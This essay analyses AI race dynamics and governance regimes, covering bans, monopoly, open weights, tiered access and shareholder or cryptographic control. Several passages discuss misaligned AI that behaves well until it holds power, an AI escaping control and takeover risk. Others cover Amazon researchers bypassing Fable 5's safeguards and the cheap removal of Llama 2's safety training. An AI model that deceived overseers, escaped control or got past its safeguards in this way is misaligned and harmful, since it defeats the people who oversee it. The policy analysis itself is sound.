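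### A smaller prize and a closer race

Under universal access, developers lose less by coming second. They can use the winner's AI anyway, so they have less reason to take risks, and enmity (*e*) falls. But if developers also share their methods, the leader's advantage shrinks and more teams can join the race. If openness halves enmity from 1 to 0.5 but cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent. Openness makes a two-team race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

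The two effects can come from different kinds of sharing. A laboratory could keep its methods secret during the race but promise everyone use of the finished AI. That would lower *e* without reducing Δ, which is the best combination in the model. But rivals would have to believe the promise, and a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to honor it.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers the loss of a lead the most important drawback of openness. Some safety work may be possible only once the AI is nearly finished. If that work takes six months and several rivals are a few weeks behind, a careful developer who stops to do it loses the lead to a less careful one. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less capable. A developer with a comfortable lead could, at least for a while, use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower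 than an unsafe one, but a developer in a close race couldn't.

Openness also has advantages for safety. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, which they test constantly. Outsiders might therefore help safety research more than they help research on abilities. They may also care more about the public good than insiders do. And if developers get used to sharing, they may expect some of the benefits of AI even if they lose the race, which would weaken their motive to race. Publishing safety techniques and goals could provide some of the advantages of openness without giving away the methods that make an AI powerful.

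Bostrom argues that openness can help a tiny group be the first to build superintelligence, which counts against the usual political case for openness. Suppose that building it takes three key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding each. A team of 100 such researchers is 95 times as likely to find any given idea, but about 860,000 times as likely to find all three. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team's advantage falls to 95 times. The tiny group would still need enough computing power to use the last idea. If computing power is the main obstacle, openness instead favours whoever already has money and data centres.

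Gan reaches a far more favourable result for an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so none has a reason to race for the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances them all together, so each takes the whole danger into account. The threshold for accepting a month of delay falls to *r*, as it does under a common rule.

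This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, since a lead of zero in their two-team model means no precautions. The results differ because their teams can still win by being reckless, while no team in Gan's model can win. Real openness is somewhere in between. The best downloadable models are about three months behind the best public ones, and Gan notes that such a delay restores part of the contest, as does any research that laboratories keep private. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Partial openness could easily make the race closer while leaving most of the prize to be won.

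### A ban that works and a ban that leaks

A fully enforced ban ends the race because nobody can win it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W*, the winner's advantage, plays the same role as enmity.

In a simplified example, two equal countries have both stopped building advanced AI, and each has an even chance of eventually getting ahead by safe means. For each country, winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and the other country winning is worth 1 − *W*. Keeping to the moratorium is then worth 1 − 0.5*W* to each. If one of them races, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster for both, but its chance of winning if disaster is avoided rises to 90 percent. Racing is then worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.1*W*), which is better only if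 *W* is above about 0.36. Both countries would therefore keep to the moratorium if they expected to live tolerably under the other's success, but either would be tempted to cheat if it expected the winner to rule the loser.

If some developers evade a ban, the race continues in secret. Secret projects can't ask outsiders to check their work, and the people running them are likely to be those who took the danger least seriously. Countries that obeyed the ban wouldn't know how far behind they were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that ignorance might make everyone more careful, but Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant here because a moratorium depends on each side seeing that the other has stopped. An imperfect ban could still be better than an open race if it left violators with few chips and slowed their progress.

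### One Western project or several

Merging the Western laboratories would remove the rivalry between them, but Forethought doubts that it would reduce racing as much as people might expect. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and a government could restrain several separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products for customers who want them. The last of these depends on customers being able to tell which product is safer, which is hard when the danger is an AI that behaves well until it has power.

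Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results are more favourable to merging. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra computing power can also make firms safer when there are only a few, because they use some of it for safety work, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many. They also find merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, since it might encourage private rivals to be more careful.

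The effect on China is harder to predict. Forethought reasons that the bigger the American lead, the less the United States needs to hurry, so speeding up now could allow a longer pause later. A project with all the West's computing power might build such a lead. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the West, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could also slow the Western project. American leaders might find it politically difficult to pause after justifying the project as a way to beat China.

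Theft of the model weights could erase the lead. A single project could probably protect its weights better than several companies could, but it would be a more tempting target, and China's spies are among the most capable. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is more likely to keep the weights from weaker groups than from China.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think. Those supporters often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If China's speed instead depends on what it sees the United States doing, an all-out American project could create much of the threat meant to justify it. Belfield's proposed allied project would reduce this danger only if China trusted the allies to restrain Washington.

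Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would probably intensify the race with China, so it wouldn't make an AI takeover much less likely. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the risk at 50 percent could accept the rest of the reasoning and still want a single project, if they expected China to react only mildly.

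### One mistake or many chances

Seth Herd prefers few developers partly because each additional one might build an AI that obeys no one. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of building such an AI, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent for five developers and 64 percent for twenty. Competition would probably also raise each developer's chance. Gan's main results assume that extra laboratories add danger only by making the others hurry. When Gan instead counts each laboratory as a separate source of danger, the laboratories sometimes slow down in response to new rivals, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one to five.

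However, the developers' chances of failure may not be independent. If they all train AI with the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, then a failure is no more likely with twenty developers than with one. Bostrom expects openness to make designs more alike. That would weaken Herd's argument, but it would also weaken the hope that many AIs will keep each other in check, since none could be trusted to restrain the others if the shared method failed.

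If a sole project's AI escapes control, nobody else has a comparable AI to contain it, and no competitor has both the expertise and the motive to point out what the project's tests miss. Suppose that five developers each have a 5 percent chance of losing control, and that the others could contain half of such failures. The chance of an uncontained failure is then about 12 percent. A sole project would be safer only if its chance of losing control were lower than that. It would have more time for safety work than a laboratory in a close race, but fewer people could notice its mistakes, and nothing would force its leaders to use the extra time well.

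The number of developers matters less if alignment turns out to be easy. If each developer had a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of twenty would do so is only about 2 percent, and the danger of giving one group so much power would be the bigger concern. If each developer's chance is 50 percent, a single project is far safer than five competing ones, but the remaining risk is still a reason for nobody to build the AI.

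## Whether each regime could be kept in place

People who think nobody should build advanced AI have to explain how they would stop those who want to. The other two regimes also take work to maintain, because a single owner has to keep rivals from catching up, and people who gain access to AI can later lose it.

### What would wear away a ban

Governments could probably stop AI development more easily today than in ten years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. Barnett, who works at MIRI, assumes a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit the size of training runs, restrict research and have states move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.

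The limit applies to training because training is much easier to detect than use. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to look for small groups of chips as well as huge data centres.

Even the chips for training may be hard to find. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the chips a secret project needs could be a small share of the total. If the world had 20 million AI processors and inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough to train a leading model. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments that see a ban coming may stockpile chips first. They may also refuse to let foreigners into military data centres, in which case even a government with nothing to hide can't prove it. New chips are easier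 to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

A developer could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory at unmonitored sites, monitoring smaller sites, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic such a run would create. Skilled developers might disguise the traffic, and monitoring smaller sites makes inspections of ordinary businesses and universities more likely.

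Better training methods do more lasting damage, because they reduce the computing power that a given model needs. If a model takes *C* operations to train today, the limit is *L*, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, the model falls below the limit after

log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*) years

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. MIRI's draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the formula gives:

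| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Legal to train after | Too small to monitor after |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 51 years |

The bottom row is based on the assumption that a ban slows progress drastically, and nobody knows whether it could. A ban would probably slow progress somewhat, since it would stop the large training runs in which researchers test many of their ideas. But if progress continued at anything like its recent pace, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and tracking down smaller computers.

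Barnett thinks restrictions on research could work at first because relatively few people can advance the field. Inspectors could track them and interview them regularly, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to hide their absence. These measures help little once AI can do the research, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes to stop developers from building AIs that can automate forbidden research. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data. If such AIs are built anyway, governments would have to keep their weights from spreading, because a secret project would probably need both the weights and unmonitored chips.

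It may be too late to keep AI from learning to program. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro excels at complex coding and improved particularly on work that takes repeated debugging and revision. A model that programs well won't necessarily do good research, but a ban that started now would leave capable assistants on private servers.

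Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either, because developers save many copies during training and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, while accepting that nobody can predict when that will be.

### Who would enforce the ban

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors could count missiles, but a leading model's weights can fit on a pocket-sized disk, so AI inspectors would have to count chips and check what they are doing. This would require monitoring hardware that can tell training from ordinary use and resist tampering by a state, and so far researchers have mostly prototypes. If neither side trusted the hardware,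 both could switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use those chips to run existing models. Countries would also need to expect punishment for breaking the rules, in an extreme case a military attack.

An authority with these powers might become the dominant group that many supporters of a ban fear. It would know where every large computer is, decide which research is legal and monitor scientists. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, objects on similar grounds to a much milder system, in which the White House vets models before release. It argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which might at first concern safety but eventually extend to censorship.

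However, if the ban also binds the enforcer, the enforcer lacks advanced AI, the most dangerous thing a monopolist has. It has inspectors and perhaps bombers, but it still depends on people who could refuse its orders. Exempting the enforcer would be much worse, because a state that inspected everyone else while running a hidden project could end up as the only owner of advanced AI, with the ban holding back its rivals. Two hostile powers that inspect each other are a better safeguard than one world authority, since each wants to catch the other cheating. Other countries would still have to trust the United States and China not to make a private deal.

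How reliable a ban has to be depends on its purpose. A ban with a 5 percent chance of failing each year would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, which might be enough for people who want a decade of safety research. Its chance of lasting a century would be 0.6 percent.

### How long one group could stay ahead

Untracked chips and better training methods threaten a monopoly as well, since they let outsiders build an equally strong model. The owner also has to prevent theft. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over a gigabit-per-second connection. Barnett adds that a developer's own people could get weights out of secure hardware much more easily than outsiders could.

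Anthropic's lead in AI hacking was useful but short, which gives some idea of how long one group can keep an ability to itself. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. They used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had similarly strong abilities. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

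A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only an account, or thousands of accounts under different names, so selling access to a model also lets competitors learn from it. The owner can look for suspicious patterns of use, or keep the model to itself and give up the revenue.

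American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of catching up by distilling American models. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains.

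GLM-5.3 is modest evidence that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. It caught up with Mythos Preview within half a year, even though the public couldn't use that model and Zhipu presumably had little chance to train on its answers. Zhipu could still have learnt from other strong models that were on sale. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slowed sharply if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

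### Measuring the lag of open models

Estimates of the lag depend on what one measures and when. Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score of 337. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it had grown by 29 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

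Open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than in general capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. In October, when Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, the best open model on the index was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that from January to May, open models lagged by an average of four months on its index of general capabilities.

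Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's open model with Anthropic's closed one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

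Public test scores may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found that they trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

To keep a lead of a few months for good, a group would have to stop others from catching up, most likely by controlling chips. It would need trackers and inspectors much like those of a ban, but it would also have advanced AI to help. That could make a monopoly easier to maintain than a ban, provided it survived long enough for the AI to do much of the enforcing.

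### Equal weights and unequal computing power

Chips are also a problem for universal access. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By a rough calculation, the United States has received 30 times as much per person as China and 75 times as much as the rest of the world. These figures show which countries could cut off others' access, but not who uses AI, because companies own most of the computing power and people elsewhere can rent it.

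If everyone had the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model with three trillion parameters, they would still need eight data-centre processors to run each copy. A hospital with one eight-processor server could run one copy, while a company with 800,000 processors could run 100,000. Their AIs would be equally clever, but in a conflict the company would have 100,000 times as much AI labour. Whether many AIs would keep each other in check therefore depends on the distribution of computing power as well as weights.

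Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which gives Moonshot a commercial reason to publish. That reason might disappear if Moonshot had enough processors of its own. If it then stopped publishing, people would keep the models they had already downloaded but gradually fall behind.

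Smaller models partly make up for the shortage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. AI that is a year behind is good enough for help with crops or contracts, but it may not be enough to resist a government that has the latest AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

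People with only hosted access can lose it quickly, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. On 9 June the company released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it to defend software.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce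 Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that account is right, the order did little to keep the ability from attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so.

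The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department has regularly used that law to send private letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but an order against every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

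On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and teams to work on shared priorities.

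The government relented within three weeks, so the loss of access was temporary. But customers had no say in it, and Anthropic ended up with more commitments to the government than before. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines kept access to it.

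### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners it had told the government about. The company objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026) reported on 8 July, in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, that the broad release would follow that Thursday.

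President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the strongest models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the order couldn't lawfully have imposed one without some basis in statute. But Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers and who can see it.

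Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounted to licensing, Conner argues, but other companies could hardly treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

Conner imagines a president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leaves out the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either has happened, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But a president who can decide in private who gets the best AI has some of a monopolist's power, even without owning a model. Conner's argument is about the lack of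 public rules for these decisions, and it seems right whatever one thinks of this administration.

The ability to withdraw a model is also the main safety advantage of hosted access. If a government learned that a model could help amateurs start a pandemic, it would want to stop all use of the model that same day. If the model's weights were open, the government would have no single service to shut down.

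### What people could undo

Nobody can recall open weights, but a government could restrict the servers needed to run a very large model, or forbid companies to rent them out for that purpose. These measures would delay widespread use, but by less each year as smaller machines become able to run models with comparable abilities.

Concentrated control is easier to undo at first. A company can publish its weights, and a legislature can break up a monopoly or take a power away from a president. But once the group in charge no longer needs anyone's labour or obedience, nobody may be able to make it give up control. People might not recognise their last chance to act before then.

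Governments can lift a ban, and developers could then resume roughly where they left off. But lifting it would not undo the deaths caused by the delay, and the country that restarted first might gain a dangerous lead. A ban can also end without any government lifting it, if a secret project succeeds.

Barnett sorts the threats to a ban by how hard they are to reverse. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, and engineers can repair a compromised monitoring system. It would be difficult to track down chips that have already spread, or to reduce a society's dependence on AI. Better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

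Barnett therefore recommends that governments prepare for a ban now, even if they don't yet want one. They should track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips. This would keep a ban possible while still letting many people use AI. But it would leave most of them with access that somebody else can switch off, and a government that knows where all the chips are could seize them more easily.

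## Arrangements that mix the three regimes

Barnett's advice to rent out computing power from large data centres mixes the regimes, since many people would use AI that a few could switch off. Other mixtures give weaker models to everyone and stronger ones to a few, or let only a few people hold the AI but let many vote on what it does. A good mixture would limit misuse by the public without letting the people who run the AI do as they like.

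### Access that depends on capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download Tier 1 systems, which are intended for learning, and use them anonymously. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and their users would have to identify themselves once the systems became strong enough. Tier 3 contains the strongest models. Only vetted organisations could use these, and they would not receive the weights. The operator would log what they did.

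A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating determines the tier:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program for schools. The program might rate 1 for its purpose and field and 2 for capability, but if it can work unsupervised for days and spend money, its autonomy could put it in Tier 3. A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

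Toh and Jain would keep Tier 3 weights private because safety tests of a published model reveal little about altered copies. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing.

The boundary of Tier 3 is less clear than the formula suggests. Toh and Jain describe the tier as "at or near the frontier", but they also want tests of dangerous capabilities to count most in deciding which models belong there. If Tier 3 means the best models of the day, last year's models will eventually drop out of it while remaining just as dangerous. If it means a fixed level of danger, it will one day include models that run on a home computer. Only the fixed level offers real protection against weapons, but it would get harder to enforce every year.

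Toh and Jain want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, and an international standards body to publish common criteria. Their proposal has no appeals procedure, which is a serious gap because a regulator could punish a critic by moving its model up a tier or refusing it access. A California court has already found that the US government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain label.

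The tiers also restrict users much more than operators. The company that runs a Tier 3 model doesn't need anyone's permission to use it, and it would hold records of what every other user did. Toh and Jain accept that their system concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad Tier 2, and access to Tier 3 for outside researchers and auditors, would reduce the problem.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

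Anthropic already runs a private version of tiered access. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities.

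Giving verified users access is better for defenders than refusing everybody. When commercial models wouldn't help Hugging Face's staff analyse the July attack, access to a model like Mythos might have solved the problem, if Anthropic had verified the staff beforehand.

This arrangement is weaker against misuse by the public, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards is using the same model as the vetted organisations. Amazon's researchers partly got past Fable 5's safeguards in June. A separately trained model without the dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would cost more to develop and might also be worse at ordinary programming.

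Anthropic writes the criteria for access to Mythos and judges the applications. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) observed that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that Anthropic rejects has to compete with firms that it accepted. Unless Anthropic provides an outside appeal, the rejected firm can only apply again or try OpenAI.

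### Project Glasswing

Defender-first releases add a time limit to tiered access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. In June the company added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose fairly.

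Members found over 10,000 flaws, but how much good the project did depends on how many of those were fixed in time and would otherwise have been found by attackers.

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that defenders had "a limited window" to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Britain's NCSC later described a rise in AI-driven attacks that began in September, at about the time an open-weight model with similar abilities ended the head start. The timing suggests a link, but hacking software was also getting better and cheaper.

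Most of the world's organisations were left out, though many still benefited. If a member fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is the best argument for helping a few defenders first, although the fix doesn't help organisations that never install updates.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product and that a $35 million fund would help secure open-source software. SecurityWeek reports that Glasswing was still expanding alongside US government partners, but only to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. Those requirements make the model harder to steal, but they exclude the badly protected organisations that need the most help.

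### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The companies handled a later discovery very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

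The public had already received mixed messages about this. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that these statements left even security experts struggling to tell how serious the problem was.

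Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, saying the discovery was new and valid. He said it concerned algorithms in current use but wouldn't say which.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most flaws, because people can protect themselves without knowing the details. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses, so an organisation can switch to them without knowing which of its old algorithms is at risk. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

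Even so, outsiders can't tell how quickly they need to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable still gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The NCSC knows about the discovery and hasn't changed that date, so the companies may just be more cautious, but a bank can't confirm that from the public statements alone.

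The secret may not last long either. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Nobody outside the arrangement can say how much time it has gained.

Those who know about the weaknesses could also abuse them. The NSA protects American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones, and a way to break common encryption would help it do that. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. Hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it, and in 2017 other attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Nothing public suggests that the NSA is exploiting the new weaknesses, and urging people to replace the old algorithms would make those weaknesses less useful to it. But for now the public cannot confirm that the NSA isn't exploiting them.

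### Bostrom's company that anyone can invest in

A government could let people own part of the company that builds the AI instead of giving them the AI itself. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including strategic rivals. In one version, no country could own more than about 20 percent.

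Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes but the same right to profits. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. The numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

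But share classes can easily defeat that aim. If the public held a billion one-vote shares and the founders held a million 1,000-vote shares, each side would have half of the votes. One more share would give the founders control, although they would be entitled to only about 0.1 percent of the profits.

Bostrom argues that open investment would still be more equal than an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared control equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

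This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a government project would represent humanity, but it is weaker as a measure of power, because the estimate concerns the value of people's shares, not their votes. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth and would probably own at least that much of the company. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries would have even less say in most realistic alternatives, and that pension funds, charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf.

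He hopes for a "dual veto" between company and state. The government could block a dangerous product, while property law and influential investors would make it hard for the government to seize the company. Recent events suggest that the company's veto is weak. The US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models with a single letter, and one of the two supply-chain designations it imposed on Anthropic has so far survived in court. Wider ownership might have brought Anthropic more allies. But investors who resist a seizure may also resist a costly pause for safety.

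### A vote is different from a copy

A related proposal would keep the number of powerful AIs small and widen political control over them. For example, a legislature could vote on an AI's priorities, or the AI could consult a digital proxy for each voter, a model that predicts what that person would want. The proxies would represent voters only if their designers were honest, since whoever trained them could bias millions of votes at once.

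Votes and shares are much safer than copies of the AI in that nobody can use them to make a virus. But they only work if somebody else carries out the result. Shareholders can take a chief executive who ignores them to court, but the court depends on officials and police to enforce its orders. Someone with a copy of the model and the hardware to run it doesn't need the chief executive's cooperation, though one copy may not achieve much against someone running a hundred thousand.

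If a controller replaced officials and police with loyal AIs and then ignored votes and shares, these rights would be unlikely to survive. They could still be effective before the replacement.

Bostrom suggests a way to build a vote into the machines. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would stop if they received too few. Of *M* countries, suppose *N* must send messages to keep the machines running. Then

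*M* − *N* + 1

countries can halt them by staying silent. With nine countries and four required messages, any six could stop the project, but five could not.

Letting the other countries shut down the AI protects people against a controller who ignores court orders, but not against one who has time to rebuild the hardware. The other countries also couldn't use the AI themselves or make it serve anyone's interests, and they might hesitate to shut down machines that their own hospitals relied on.

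Developers could instead train the AI to refuse major orders that the legislature hasn't approved, much as Soviet commanders refused to storm the parliament in 1991. But whoever can retrain the AI can remove the refusal, so the legislature would also need control over retraining. A restriction written only into a contract, as Anthropic's was with the Pentagon, would be far weaker.

### Several holders who check one another

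A group of companies, branches of government or states could each hold advanced AI and use it to watch the others. Barak's *All Watched Over* credits checks and balances with keeping the United States free, and this arrangement applies the same idea to AI. The public would use filtered services, so misuse by the public would be less of a danger than with open weights. However, each additional holder gives thieves another target. If each of ten holders had a 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18 percent.

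Counting the holders of advanced AI can be misleading. If five holders have equal shares of the world's AI computing power, three would have to combine to hold a majority. If their shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, the two largest can combine to outmatch the rest, and everyone's safety depends on those two staying rivals.

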